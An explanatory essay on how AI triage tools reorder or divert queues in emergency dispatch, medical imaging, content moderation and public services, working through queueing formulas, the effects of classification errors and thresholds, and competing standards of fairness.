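# Fairness and failure when AI triage allocates scarce human attention

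## What is AI triage, and what does it do to everyone else in the queue?

Triage is the sorting of cases by urgency when there are too few people to attend to all of them at once. In a hospital emergency department, a nurse briefly assesses each new patient and decides who can safely wait. Dispatchers sort emergency calls in much the same way, radiologists sort scans, and social workers sort reports of child neglect. In AI triage, a model makes the first assessment. It estimates how urgent each case is from the call, image or form, and the case moves up the queue, down it, or off it based on that estimate.

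In all of these settings, a *case* is one call, patient, scan, report or application waiting for a person's attention. A *reviewer* is the person whose time is scarce: the dispatcher, nurse, radiologist, social worker or investigator. The baseline for judging any triage scheme is *first come, first served*, which means handling cases in order of arrival. Many services had a person doing some sorting before they adopted the software, so this baseline is somewhat artificial, but it makes the downsides of sorting easy to see.

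### Ordering, diverting and deciding

Triage software either orders the queue or diverts cases from it. Ordering puts flagged cases at the front, and unflagged cases wait behind them. Diverting a case means sending it to another service or closing it without review.

Neither is supposed to decide the case. When a triage tool moves a suspicious head scan to the top of the list, a radiologist still reads the scan and makes the diagnosis, and still reads the unflagged scans later. A program that refuses a benefit claim on its own authority is an automated decision-maker rather than a triage tool, and it raises different problems. But if a diverted case never reaches a reviewer, or a case sits at the back of a queue that never clears, the sorting has in practice decided the case for the person concerned.

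Using AI to order a queue is most established in medical imaging. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared more than 87 AI triage devices for scans over the past decade, according to *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices*, by FDA researchers Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues (2025). Most of these devices look for a single condition, such as one type of stroke. Online platforms use a similar arrangement for content moderation, the main example in *Design and Scheduling of an AI-based Queueing System* (Lee, Namkoong and Zeng, 2024). One model filters out posts that are almost certainly harmless, a second sorts the rest by type, and a human moderator decides. Government intake offices also use scoring tools to help choose which reports of neglect or which benefit claims an official looks into.

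The clearest examples of AI triage in American 911 centres are of diversion. Many centres are short of staff and receive large numbers of non-emergency calls, which some now let AI handle (Iowa Public Radio, *How AI is lifting the burden on emergency call centers*, 2026). According to the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2025), an AI assistant in Jefferson County, Colorado, handles up to 40% of the calls for service on the administrative line, which is separate from the emergency line.

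On December 3, Carey (2026) reported in *Survey* that 42% of 911 centres were using, piloting or evaluating AI, based on a survey of 740 emergency-communications professionals. A day later, SecurityInfoWatch's *Survey Finds Two-Thirds of 911 Centers Are Using or Exploring AI* (2026) gave the higher figure in its title for what appears to be the same research, by the professional association APCO International and RapidSOS, a company that sells technology to these centres. The gap presumably depends on how loosely "exploring" is defined. Both figures cover AI of any kind, including transcription and translation, and count centres that are only considering it along with those already using it. Respondents wanted AI to start with routine jobs like these and with non-emergency calls. The share of centres where software changes the order of emergency calls must be lower than 42%, and could be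 far lower.

The largest planned deployment is in Britain, where NHS England is adding a triage tool to the NHS App. According to NHS England's *NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times*, the tool is due to reach more than 200,000 patients within twelve months and every user of the app by April 2028. HTN's *NHS App AI triage tool pilot highlights benefits* (2026) places those first 200,000 in London. The tool asks about symptoms, adapts its follow-up questions to the answers, sometimes requests photos, and writes a summary for clinicians. It can then divert patients to a pharmacy, a community service or self-care advice, or help with ordering by giving clinicians the information they need to prioritise. In a trial at a general practice in Sussex, the number of people queuing on the phone fell by 29%. That helps people trying to call, but patients who move from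 the phone to the app may still need a doctor, and the figure doesn't measure how long they wait for one.

### Why busy queues are so slow

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, helps explain what sorting does. Its two basic quantities are how often cases arrive and how long a reviewer spends on each (the *service time*). The arrival rate multiplied by the service time is the *load*, written ρ (rho), which is the share of the reviewer's time that arriving work takes up.

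If a single reviewer spends 10 minutes on the average case, and 5.4 cases arrive per hour at random moments, the reviewer has 54 minutes of work per hour, a load of 0.9. The average wait is an hour and a half, even though the reviewer has six spare minutes in every hour.

Backlogs form because cases arrive in random clumps and some take forty minutes. The reviewer also has quiet spells, but cannot use them to work on cases that have not arrived yet. Once a backlog forms, the reviewer can clear it only in the six spare minutes per hour. Raising the load to 0.95 halves that to three minutes, so each backlog takes about twice as long to clear.

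Odoni (2006), in *Queueing Systems*, a set of MIT lecture slides, gives the example of an airport runway that each aircraft occupies for 75 seconds on average. At 30 aircraft an hour, the load is 0.625 and the average wait is 69 seconds. At 45 an hour, the load is 0.94 and the average wait is 625 seconds, so 50% more traffic makes the wait about nine times as long. Adding 1% more traffic lengthens the wait by about 3% at the lower load and 19% at the higher one. Services that need triage tend to run at high load, since a service with plenty of slack has no queue worth sorting.

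The formula behind the hour and a half is short enough to derive. A newly arrived case has to wait for two things. The first is whatever remains of the case the reviewer is already working on. Call its average W₀, counting it as zero when the reviewer is idle. The second is all the cases already in line. If the average wait is W, then the average number in line is the arrival rate times W, and the work they represent is that number times the service time, which comes to ρW. So

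W = W₀ + ρW, which rearranges to W = W₀/(1−ρ).

In the running example, service times follow an exponential distribution, with many short cases and a few very long ones. A case in progress therefore has another 10 minutes to go on average, however long the reviewer has already spent on it. The reviewer is busy 90% of the time, so W₀ is 0.9 × 10 = 9 minutes, and the average wait is 9/0.1 = 90 minutes.

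### What moving some cases forward costs the rest

The result for a queue in which urgent cases go first comes from *Priority Assignment in Waiting Line Problems* (1954), by Alan Cobham of the US Navy's Operations Evaluation Group. The example in its abstract is a crowded communication channel on which urgent messages jump ahead of routine ones. The Dutch mathematicians Kesten and Runnenburg later treated the one-server case more rigorously in *Priority in waiting line problems*, writing of Cobham's version that "we did not understand his proof". They assumed that cases of each class arrive at random and independently, that the reviewer takes the highest class present and follows order of arrival within it, and that the reviewer never drops a case halfway through.

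The derivation is the same bookkeeping as before. Let ρ₁ be the part of the load that comes from the front class. A front-class case waits for the case in hand and for the front-class cases ahead of it, and nothing else:

W₁ = W₀ + ρ₁W₁, so W₁ = W₀/(1−ρ₁).

Everyone else waits for the case in hand, for all the cases already in line of both classes, and also for every front-class case that turns up in the meantime and goes straight past them. When you add those up, the wait is

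W₂ = W₀/((1−ρ₁)(1−ρ)).

Suppose that 10% of cases are urgent, that they take no longer than the others, and that the triage is perfect, meaning the software flags every urgent case and nothing else. Then ρ₁ is 0.09. The urgent cases wait 9/0.91 = 9.9 minutes instead of 90, and the rest wait 98.9 minutes.

This is a very good trade, because one case in ten waits 80 minutes less and the other nine each wait a little under 9 minutes longer. That helps explain why triage is popular and why people who run emergency services regard it as obviously right. The nine added waits of 8.9 minutes total about 80 minutes, the same amount the urgent case saved, so the average wait across all cases is still 90 minutes.

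The size of the gain depends heavily on the load. Here is the same queue, with perfect triage and one urgent case in ten, at several loads:

| Load | Everyone, first come, first served (minutes) | Urgent cases, with triage (minutes) | All other cases, with triage (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 5.3 | 10.5 |
| 0.8 | 40 | 8.7 | 43.5 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 9.9 | 98.9 |
| 0.95 | 190 | 10.5 | 209.9 |
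| 1.05 | grows without limit | 11.2 | grows without limit |

At a load of 0.5, triage saves an urgent case less than five minutes and is hardly worthwhile. At 0.95, it saves three hours. With triage, urgent cases wait only slightly longer at the higher load, because the cases behind them absorb nearly all of the added delay.

In the last row, more work arrives than the reviewer can do. Without triage, everyone's wait would keep growing, and everyone would complain. With triage, Odoni shows, the top classes still have finite, steady waits, while waits in the lowest classes grow without limit. In this example, the backlog of ordinary cases keeps growing by about seven a day, but a manager who watches only the response time for urgent cases would see it rise from 10.5 to 11.2 minutes and would have no reason to think anything had gone wrong.

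Under these formulas, the wait at the back is the wait at the front divided by (1−ρ), so at a load of 0.9 it is ten times as long, no matter how many cases have priority. Both waits grow as more cases are given priority. If half of all cases were urgent, they would wait 16.4 minutes and the others 163.6.

So far we have assumed that the reviewer finishes each case before starting the next, but a radiologist may interrupt a routine scan when a suspected stroke comes in. *Recitation 13*, a teaching note from the Israeli university Technion, derives the waiting times for this case too. In the running example, allowing interruptions cuts the urgent wait from 9.9 minutes to about one and adds about one minute to everyone else's. That would be a good trade if the reviewer could resume the interrupted case exactly where they left off, as the formula assumes, but this may be unrealistic for careful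 work.

Adding reviewers shortens all the waits, but priorities still shorten the wait for the front class and lengthen it for the other. In the note's example, ten servers are each busy 70% of the time and spend a minute per customer. The average wait is 4.4 seconds without priorities. With priorities, it is 2.2 seconds for the front class and 7.3 for the other.

### The conservation of waiting

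The average had to stay at exactly 90 minutes. In *A conservation law for a wide class of queueing disciplines*, Kleinrock (1965) proved that the sum of each class's average wait, weighted by its share of the load, is the same for every order of service in a large family. When all classes take equally long to handle, the plain average wait cannot change either. Sorting moves waiting from some people to others without adding reviewers or removing work.

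The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1982), in *On Kleinrock's Theorem*, thought the one-server proof trivial. If a reviewer swaps two cases handled back to back, the case that moves later waits longer by the other's service time, and the case that moves earlier waits less by the other's service time. When each change is multiplied by that case's own service time, the increase and the decrease both equal the product of the two service times, so the weighted total wait stays the same. Any reordering is a series of such swaps, so it doesn't change the total either.

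Dijkstra also showed that the law is not quite true with several servers. Suppose three cases arrive together at a desk with two servers. Two cases need one minute each, and the third needs two. If both short cases go first, the weighted total is 2. If the long case starts immediately alongside a short one, the total is 1. The discrepancy comes from unequal service times and is minor for most purposes. The law's main assumptions matter much more. They are that no reviewer sits idle while a case waits, and that sorting changes neither which cases arrive nor how long they take. Real triage schemes violate these assumptions in a few important ways.

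**Some cases take longer than others.** The law then fixes only the load-weighted total, so the plain average can change. Suppose that urgent cases take 28 minutes and the rest take 8, which keeps the overall average at 10 and the load at 0.9. First come, first served now gives an average wait of 122 minutes. Putting the urgent cases first cuts their wait to 16 minutes but raises the average over everyone to 149, because many quick cases are now stuck behind a few slow ones. Putting the urgent cases last lowers the overall average to 66 minutes but makes the urgent cases wait nearly six hours. Average waiting time can therefore mislead anyone who uses it to judge a triage scheme, because it can improve when the sickest people are sent to the back.

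**The software diverts cases.** Diversion removes work from the queue, and near full load even a small reduction in work shortens the wait considerably. If the software diverts one case in ten from the original example, the load drops to 0.81 and the average wait falls from 90 minutes to 43, a reduction that reordering the queue could not achieve. But that average covers only the people still in the queue. If half of the diverted cases come back because they need a reviewer, the average wait is 59 minutes, and the people who come back have also lost the time they spent being diverted. The diverted cases also tend to be the easy ones, so a system that takes 40% of the calls off a line has probably removed much less than 40% of the work.

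**The AI changes how long the work takes.** A tool that shortens the average case from 10 minutes to 9 cuts the wait to 38 minutes, and everyone benefits. One example is the note-taking software that NHS England is rolling out alongside its triage tool. In a pilot at one London emergency department, it saved clinicians 47 minutes per shift, enough for each of them to see one more patient. But if the reviewer has to spend one extra minute per case reading the AI's summary and checking its score, the load rises to 0.99 and the average wait to 18 hours. No real service would stay at that load long enough for the average wait to get that high, but a seemingly small extra task could still cancel everything gained from triage.

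Faster work and fewer cases can reduce waiting for the queue as a whole, but sorting alone can't. The case for sorting has to be that a minute of waiting matters more for some people than for others.

### Which case should go first?

If a minute of waiting does more harm in some cases than in others, we can try to measure that harm. Let *c* be the harm done by one more minute of waiting, with a separate value for each class of case. We then want to find the order of handling cases that minimizes the total harm.

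The general rule is to serve first the case with the highest delay cost per unit of service time. When all cases take equally long, this means putting the class with the highest delay cost first. Queueing theorists call this the *cμ rule* because it ranks cases by the delay cost, *c*, times the service rate, μ (mu), which is one divided by the average service time. It is also known as Smith's rule, and *Scheduling Jobs with Stochastic Holding Costs* (2021) traces it to an early paper by Smith on ordering a fixed batch of jobs.

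In an example from Technion's note, the rule gives a counterintuitive result. Waiting costs one type of customer 3 dollars a minute and another type 5 dollars. The server can handle ten of the first type per minute but only five of the second. Multiplying cost by service rate gives indices of 30 and 25, so the customers whose delay costs less go first, because they are served faster. The proof uses the conservation law. If you swap the priority of two neighbouring classes, one class's load-weighted wait rises by exactly as much as the other's falls, so the total cost falls whenever the class with the higher index moves ahead.

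Urgency alone is therefore not quite the right basis for ranking cases. In the example where urgent cases take 28 minutes and the others take 8, the urgent cases should go first only if a minute's delay does them at least three and a half times as much harm as it does the others. A suspected stroke easily meets that threshold when compared with a sprained ankle, but one kind of benefit application might well not meet it when compared with another.

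The simple rule assumes that each further minute of waiting does the same harm as the last, which is rarely true of illness. In 1995 Jan Van Mieghem proposed a generalised version that ranks each case by the harm the next minute would do, given how long the case has already waited, multiplied by the service rate. A routine case can then overtake a fresh urgent one if it has waited long enough. Lee and colleagues proved a step that Van Mieghem had only stated, and extended the rule to software that sometimes misclassifies cases. But *Improving Upon the generalized c-mu rule* (2025) notes that this line of work assumes the harm done by the next minute never falls as the wait grows. That looks doubtful for some emergencies. In a cardiac arrest, nearly all the harm happens in the first minutes, so another minute of waiting does little further harm by the second half hour.

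A more basic difficulty is that somebody has to choose the delay costs, *c*, which the mathematics takes as given. How many minutes of one person's pain are worth one minute of another person's danger is a moral question, and any triage system implies an answer, even if nobody wrote it down. A scheme that sends all flagged cases to the front in order of arrival assigns one delay cost to everything it flags and a lower one to everything else. This can go badly wrong with single-disease tools, because "everything else" includes patients with other urgent conditions. In simulations of brain imaging, Mastrianni and colleagues found that such tools cut the wait for the diseases they target but can substantially delay patients with other, equally urgent ones.

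### Two kinds of mistake, and two kinds of attention

No triage system is perfect, and four terms describe how far one falls short. *Sensitivity* is the share of urgent cases the AI flags. *Specificity* is the share of non-urgent cases it leaves unflagged. *Under-triage* means giving a case less priority than its urgency warrants, and *over-triage* means giving it more.

Sensitivity and specificity are easy to misread. If a tool with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity sorts 1,000 cases, of which 100 are urgent, it flags 90 of the urgent cases and misses 10. It also flags 90 of the 900 non-urgent cases. The *flag rate*, the share of all cases flagged, is therefore 18%, and half of the cases at the front of the queue are not urgent. These mistakes also change how long correctly sorted cases wait, because all cases share the same queue.

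How a triage mistake affects a person depends on whether that person wants to be seen, which the formulas leave out. A caller with chest pain wants the ambulance as soon as possible, so under-triage is the dangerous error, and over-triage helps the caller slightly at other people's expense. A family suspected of neglect or a claimant suspected of fraud is in the opposite position, because the reviewer's attention is an investigation, with interviews, demands for documents and perhaps a suspended payment. Over-triage is the error that hurts them, and a long wait is no hardship for someone who has done nothing wrong. If the office has more reports than it can look into, the cases at the back of the queue are never investigated.

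The same difference in flag rates can therefore benefit or burden the people flagged. If a tool flags one neighbourhood's residents twice as often as another's with equal need, the first neighbourhood gets faster ambulances when the tool allocates help, and more inspectors when it allocates scrutiny.

In many queues, review can help one person and harm another. Quick review of a post reported as hateful can protect the person it targets, but the moderator may take down a legitimate post. Child-welfare reports are the hardest example. A visit may rescue the child, but it puts the parents through an ordeal whether or not they did anything wrong. The delay cost *c* falls mostly on the child, who did not file the report and may not know there is a queue. A needless visit harms the whole family, and the cμ rule has no term for that harm.

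## What happens to waiting times when the AI misjudges urgency?

With perfect triage, the urgent cases in the running example wait 9.9 minutes instead of 90. Now suppose the AI makes mistakes, with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9. The load is still 0.9, one case in ten is still urgent, and both kinds of case still take 10 minutes on average. Out of 1,000 cases, the AI flags 80 of the 100 urgent ones and 90 of the 900 others, so the flag rate q is 17%.

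Cobham's formulas still apply here because they depend only on the amount of work at the front of the queue, regardless of whether it belongs there. Flagged cases contribute 0.9 × 0.17 = 0.153 to the load, so they wait 9/(1−0.153) = 10.6 minutes. Unflagged cases wait ten times as long, 106.3 minutes. A tool that flagged 17% of cases at random would produce the same two waits, since accuracy only changes which cases get which wait.

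Of the 100 urgent cases, the 80 that the AI identifies wait 10.6 minutes on average, and the 20 it misses wait 106.3. The overall average is 29.8 minutes, a third of the wait without triage and three times the wait with perfect triage. The missed cases account for 71% of the total waiting time for urgent cases.

The misses also cause nearly all of the increase in the average wait for urgent cases. If the AI still missed a fifth of the urgent cases but raised no false alarms, urgent cases would wait an average of 27.2 minutes. If it caught every urgent case but raised just as many false alarms, they would wait an average of 10.9 minutes.

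### Being missed is worse than having no triage

An urgent case that the AI misses waits 16 minutes longer than it would have without the software. A more accurate tool would miss fewer urgent cases, but flagged cases would still overtake each one it missed. Unflagged cases wait the first come, first served time of 90 minutes divided by (1−ρq), where ρ is the service's utilisation and q is the share of cases flagged, so they wait more than 90 minutes whenever the AI flags anything.

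Are urgent cases better off on the whole? Write s for the sensitivity and W for the wait under first come, first served. A share s of the urgent cases waits (1−ρ)W/(1−ρq), and the rest wait W/(1−ρq). Averaging the two gives

U = W(1−ρs)/(1−ρq).

The average wait for urgent cases, U, is shorter than W exactly when the tool's sensitivity, s, is greater than its flag rate, q. You therefore learn very little from a vendor's claim of 80% sensitivity until you know what share of cases the tool flags. If it flags 80% of all cases, the average urgent wait doesn't get any shorter.

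This condition is easy to meet. The overall flag rate is a weighted average of the rates at which the tool flags urgent and non-urgent cases, so any tool that flags urgent cases more often than non-urgent ones will pass, at any load. The result also holds if urgent cases take longer to handle, as long as handling time depends on the case itself and not on whether the AI flagged it. But the same condition applies to any subset of urgent cases, so a tool can shorten waits for urgent cases as a whole while lengthening them for a kind it recognises badly.

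### Why flagging more cases can slow down the urgent ones

Most triage models produce a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which a case counts as flagged. Missing an urgent case is so costly that lowering the threshold seems like the cautious choice. Here is the running example with one tool at several thresholds, from strict to lax:

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Flag rate | Flagged cases wait (minutes) | Unflagged cases wait (minutes) | Urgent cases wait, on average (minutes) |
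|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.90 | 17% | 10.6 | 106.3 | 29.8 |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 27% | 11.9 | 118.9 | 22.6 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 45.5% | 15.2 | 152.4 | 22.1 |
| 0.99 | 0.20 | 81.9% | 34.2 | 342.3 | 37.3 |
| 1.00 | 0.00 | 100% | 90 | none | 90 |

Lowering the threshold helps at first. But from the third row to the fourth, the average wait for urgent cases grows by 15 minutes, even though the tool now catches 99 urgent cases in 100. The four newly caught cases each wait about two hours less, but the tool also flags 360 more non-urgent cases. These share the front of the queue with the 95 urgent cases that the tool was already catching, each of which now waits 19 minutes longer. The one urgent case it still misses waits more than three hours longer than before. In the last row, the tool flags every case, so the queue is back to first come, first served.

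The second and third rows are harder to choose between. Their averages differ by only half a minute. The third row misses 5 urgent cases instead of 10, but each of those 5 waits over half an hour longer than a missed case in the second row. I don't think the formula is enough to settle that choice.

One advantage of over-triage over under-triage is that the reviewer finds out about it. A radiologist who opens a flagged scan and sees nothing urgent can set it aside, whereas an urgent scan that the AI missed is still unopened. *Scheduling with Predictions* (Cho, Henderson and Shmoys, 2022) models a single reader with a batch of scans and known error rates, who can tell whether a scan is urgent after reading a fixed fraction of it. The paper proves that a simple threshold rule for when to set scans aside is optimal in this setting. It can be better to finish a false alarm than to set it aside,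 because finishing may take very little time. If the reader is halfway through, interrupting makes sense only if delay does more than twice as much harm to an urgent patient as to a non-urgent one. The model also assumes that the whole batch is there from the start and that the reader can resume an interrupted scan without losing any work.

### What to do with the doubtful cases

A single threshold treats a case that narrowly misses it like one that is obviously harmless. The earliest work on imperfect sorting tried to avoid this. Van der Zee and Theil (1961), in *Priority Assignment in Waiting-Line Problems Under Conditions of Misclassification*, took Cobham's queue with one server and two priorities, allowed for classification errors, and derived the expected waits. They recommended a third, "mixed" group for uncertain cases, where a customer's probability of belonging to the first group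 falls within an interval determined by the arrival rates and service times.

*Complexity-Based Triage* (Saghafian, Hopp and colleagues, 2011) describes the original scheme as assigning priorities probabilistically within the mixed group. A simpler version serves the whole group as a middle class, between the other two. In the running example, the front class is the 170 cases in 1,000 that the tool flags at the strictest threshold, and the middle class is the 285 more that it would flag at 0.95 and 0.6. The front class still waits 10.6 minutes, the middle class waits 18.0, and the back class waits 152.4. The average wait for urgent cases falls to 18.8 minutes, shorter than with any single threshold in the table.

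According to Cho and colleagues, the results of the 1961 analysis hold when the error rates are known and very small. These assumptions are its weak point, because a tool that misses one urgent case in five has a large error rate.

Argon and Ziya (2009), in *Priority Assignment Under Imperfect Information on Customer Type Identities*, modelled a queue with two types of customer, where the server can't see which type anyone is. Each customer comes with a signal, which is the probability of belonging to the type that should go first. They proved that adding priority classes, even beyond three, lowers the average cost of waiting, and that always serving the customer with the highest signal beats any finite number of classes. They also showed that, roughly, if two tools produce signals with the same average, the better tool is the one whose signals are spread further towards 0 and 1.

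This result, which seems to favour dropping thresholds and taking cases in order of score, assumes that waiting costs are linear, so that the tenth hour does as much harm as the first. When Argon and Ziya simulated quadratic costs, where each further minute does more harm than the last, ranking by highest score did poorly. A two-class policy did well, as did an extension of the generalised cμ rule, which accounts for how long a case has already waited.

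In the running example, using all four thresholds in the table to make five classes lowers the average wait for urgent cases to 16.7 minutes. But one urgent case in a hundred ends up in the last class, where the wait is 342 minutes. If harm grows in proportion to the wait, the time saved in the earlier classes outweighs that long wait. If harm grows with the square of the wait, that one case accounts for far more than its share of the harm.

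### Allowing for the AI's error rate

Lee and colleagues start from this growing harm. Their Pcμ rule adapts the generalised cμ rule to an AI that sometimes mislabels cases. To estimate how much harm the next minute of waiting will do, it averages the harm for each true class, weighted by the probability that a case with that label belongs to that class. Those probabilities come from the *confusion matrix*, a table of how often cases of each true class receive each label. The naive method instead treats the predicted class as the true one.

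In the running example, with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9, 47% of flagged cases and 2.4% of unflagged ones are truly urgent. Suppose the harm of the next minute of waiting is proportional to the time already waited, and is ten times as great for an urgent case as for a non-urgent one that has waited equally long. The naive rule serves an unflagged case first only when it has waited ten times as long as the oldest flagged case. The corrected weights are 5.2 for flagged cases and 1.2 for unflagged ones, which lowers that ratio to 4.3. If the oldest flagged case has waited 15 minutes, an unflagged case goes first after waiting about 65 minutes instead of 150. Accounting for the AI's errors therefore gets unflagged cases served sooner, including the urgent ones it missed.

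Lee and colleagues proved that no feasible policy does better than this rule in the limit as the load approaches 1. They then tested it on simulated content moderation, using real comments from a public dataset and a language model fine-tuned to detect toxic ones. The simulation had ten classes of comment, with higher delay costs for toxic ones, and a load of about 1. They measured each policy's extra cost over an ideal policy that knows every comment's true class. The corrected rule's extra cost was about 30% smaller than the naive rule's. It was 60–70% smaller than that of a policy trained by deep reinforcement learning, even though that policy was the best of 672 training configurations.

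The comments and the classifier's errors were real, but the researchers chose the arrival pattern, the review times and the delay costs. The proof also assumes that each further minute of delay does more harm than the last and that the service knows its confusion matrix. The second assumption is hard to meet. As the researchers acknowledge, estimates from past data can be biased if the data mostly come from posts that a human reviewed, and breaking news can shift the mix of posts within hours. The advantage still held in two further tests with changing conditions.

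### Skipping the diagnosis

All the methods so far take the AI's output as given and decide how to use it. In *Feature-Driven Priority Queuing*, Singh, Gurvich and Van Mieghem instead train the AI to choose the priority itself. In the usual two-step design, a model predicts what is wrong with the patient, and a fixed table then assigns that diagnosis to a queue. In the direct design, the model goes straight from the image to a queue, and its training penalises harmful waits rather than wrong diagnoses.

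Suppose an X-ray has a 60% chance of showing something harmless and a 40% chance of showing a collapsed lung. The two-step tool picks the more likely diagnosis and sends the patient to the routine queue, ignoring the 40% chance that makes the case urgent. A tool that predicts urgency directly can put the patient near the front without choosing a diagnosis.

Singh, Gurvich and Van Mieghem tested both designs on 112,120 chest X-rays, according to Kellogg Insight's *How a Different AI Approach Can Cut the Queue* (2026), an article from the business school where two of them work. Clinicians ranked 13 lung conditions by urgency, and an image classifier sorted the X-rays into four queues, from critical to routine. In simulation, the direct design cut total waiting costs by more than 30%. In theory, the two designs perform equally well only if the diagnosis is always right.

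That 30% is a reduction in delay cost, which weights an urgent patient's minute more heavily than a routine patient's, so it doesn't measure how many minutes anyone saved. As Lee and colleagues point out, the analysis also relies on linear delay costs and on priorities that stay fixed while a case waits. The direct design is probably harder to adjust, too. A hospital with a two-step tool can change the priority of a diagnosis by editing the table, but the direct design builds the hospital's view of which waits matter most into the model, so changing it presumably means retraining.

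### Why the most accurate model can be the wrong one

Accuracy, the share of cases that a tool classifies correctly, is a poor guide to how a tool affects waiting times. In the running example, 90% of cases aren't urgent, so a tool that never flags anything is 90% accurate, but it leaves the urgent wait at 90 minutes. A tool with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9 is 89% accurate and cuts that wait to 29.8 minutes. With a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.6, accuracy falls to 63.5%, but the urgent wait is even shorter.

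Even among usable models, higher accuracy doesn't guarantee a lower queueing cost. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned 500 versions of their toxicity classifier and calculated the lowest achievable queueing cost for each. Among versions with an accuracy of 80–85%, that cost varied by up to 15–20%, and some less accurate versions did better than more accurate ones. Choosing the version by its queueing cost beat conventional training by only 2–3% in their example, so a service that already has a sensible model may gain little from doing this. The rankings of the conventional methods also changed with the proportion of toxic comments, so the best model for one queue may not be the best for another.

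Accuracy weights misses and false alarms equally, but in a queue they rarely do equal harm. *Scheduling with Service-Time Information* (Chen and Dong, 2021) studied a queue where a minute of waiting matters equally for every customer and the aim is to serve quick cases first. It found that sending a quick case to the back is worse than letting a slow one into the front. In one simulation, a model that explained only 3% of the variation in service times, but rarely sent a quick case to the back, still cut the average queue by more than half compared with first come, first served.

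Wrongly promoting a patient sometimes does more harm than wrongly demoting one. Saghafian and colleagues modelled an emergency department that sorts patients by complexity as well as urgency, and found that mistaking a complex patient for a simple one did slightly more harm than the reverse. If simple patients go first, this mistake moves a complex patient ahead, presumably doing more harm because a slow patient at the front delays everybody behind. Their scheme kept its advantage with error rates of 5% to 25%.

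### The best threshold depends on the load

The threshold that gives urgent cases the shortest average wait is different on a quiet day and a busy one. These are the urgent averages for the same tool and the same four thresholds, at several loads:

| Load | 0.80 / 0.90 (minutes) | 0.90 / 0.80 (minutes) | 0.95 / 0.60 (minutes) | 0.99 / 0.20 (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.6 | **6.4** | 6.8 | 8.6 |
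| 0.8 | 16.7 | **14.3** | 15.1 | 24.1 |
| 0.9 | 29.8 | 22.6 | **22.1** | 37.3 |
| 0.95 | 54.4 | 37.1 | **32.6** | 50.9 |
| 0.99 | 247.6 | 147.3 | 107.2 | **104.1** |

The columns give sensitivity and specificity, and the best result in each row is in bold. As the load rises, it becomes better to flag more cases. This follows from the formula for U, because lowering the threshold to flag another batch of cases helps urgent cases on average only if the batch's share of urgent cases is greater than the overall share (here 10%) times U/W. At a load of 0.5 and the second threshold, U/W is 0.64, so the next batch would need to be at least 6.4% urgent. At a load of 0.95, U/W is 0.20, so 2% is enough. The next batch is 2.7% urgent, so flagging it helps at a load of 0.95 but not at 0.5.

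Near full load, cases at the back of the queue bear almost all the delay, so keeping urgent cases out of the back matters more than keeping the front short. Chen and Dong reach a similar conclusion for sorting by service time, and their rule sends a smaller share of cases to the back as the load rises. With the settings in their main example, that share is about 11% at a load of 0.9 and about 6% at 0.95.

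In the bottom row of the table, where the load is 0.99, the laxest threshold gives the shortest average wait by three minutes, but an urgent case that it misses waits 87 hours, compared with 30 hours at the next threshold. The stricter threshold is the better choice if the third day of waiting is worse than the first.

All of this assumes that sorting takes none of the reviewers' time. If they have to do some of it themselves, whether to sort at all also depends on the load. Sun, Argon and Ziya (2022), in *When to Triage in Service Systems with Hidden Customer Class Identities?*, study a single server who can either serve a customer immediately or first spend time on an error-prone check of how important that customer is. They compared checking everyone with checking no one and found that the information from checking is most useful at moderate loads, since it adds little in a quiet queue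 and takes time the server can't spare in a very busy one. When the check is quick enough to be worth doing, they show that checking new arrivals only when unchecked customers make up a large enough part of the queue is better than checking everyone.

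## When are unequal waits unfair, and how do accuracy gaps produce them?

The averages so far have combined all urgent cases. But a tool that catches 80% of urgent cases overall might catch 90% in one group of people and 60% in another, so that equally ill people would wait very different lengths of time. Explaining why that seems unfair requires a standard for which inequalities matter, because triage makes people wait unequally on purpose. At least four such standards are in use, and they conflict.

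### Four standards for a fair queue

The most familiar standard of fairness in a queue is order of arrival. *Perspectives on Queues* (Larson, 1987) defined social injustice as a violation of first in, first out, and argued that such violations can infuriate customers. *Quantifying Fairness in Queuing Systems* (Avi-Itzhak, Levy and Raz, 2008) surveyed attempts to measure this kind of fairness. Such measures typically weigh how long ago a case arrived against how much service it needs, and neither quantity reflects how urgent the case is. For example, *Analysis of a Queueing Fairness Measure* sets out a principle that favours the shorter of two jobs that arrive together.

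The moral case for serving people in order of arrival is narrower than its popularity suggests. *First Come, First Served?* (John and Millum, 2020) argues that time spent waiting has no moral weight in itself. Suppose a government announces that it will hand out a scarce flu drug and will decide who qualifies by the end of the week, and frightened people start queuing outside the building at once. John and Millum doubt that this obliges the government to give them any priority.

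John and Millum defend a duty not to cut in line where a reasonably just queue already exists, because the other people in it have kept to its rules. But an express checkout also lets later arrivals finish first, and shoppers don't seem to feel wronged, because the rules allow it. Triage under a published rule looks more like the express checkout than like cutting in. They also think order of arrival is fair among people in relevantly similar circumstances, where it works much like a lottery. So it is a good way to order equally urgent cases, but it gives little reason to object to sorting by urgency.

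Emergency triage prioritizes people by need, and the cμ rule is one way to make that standard precise. In *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, Moon and Guha (2026) criticize ranking people by need, but they accept that lotteries and order of arrival may be ethically or politically unworkable when some people's needs are far more acute than others'.

A standard of equal waits for equal urgency requires that equally urgent cases wait equally long on average, whatever neighbourhood people live in or language they speak. Liu and Garg (2024) apply a version of this standard to city inspections in *Redesigning Service Level Agreements*, asking whether similar requests get comparable service in every borough.

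Finally, many services limit the longest waits. San Francisco and Philadelphia, for example, aim to repair potholes within three days 90% of the time. Such a limit protects people whose long waits an average would hide. Serving people in order of arrival doesn't protect them, because a person who happens to arrive just behind a large group waits longer than average even when nobody cuts in (Zhou and Soman, 2008, *Consumers' waiting in queues*).

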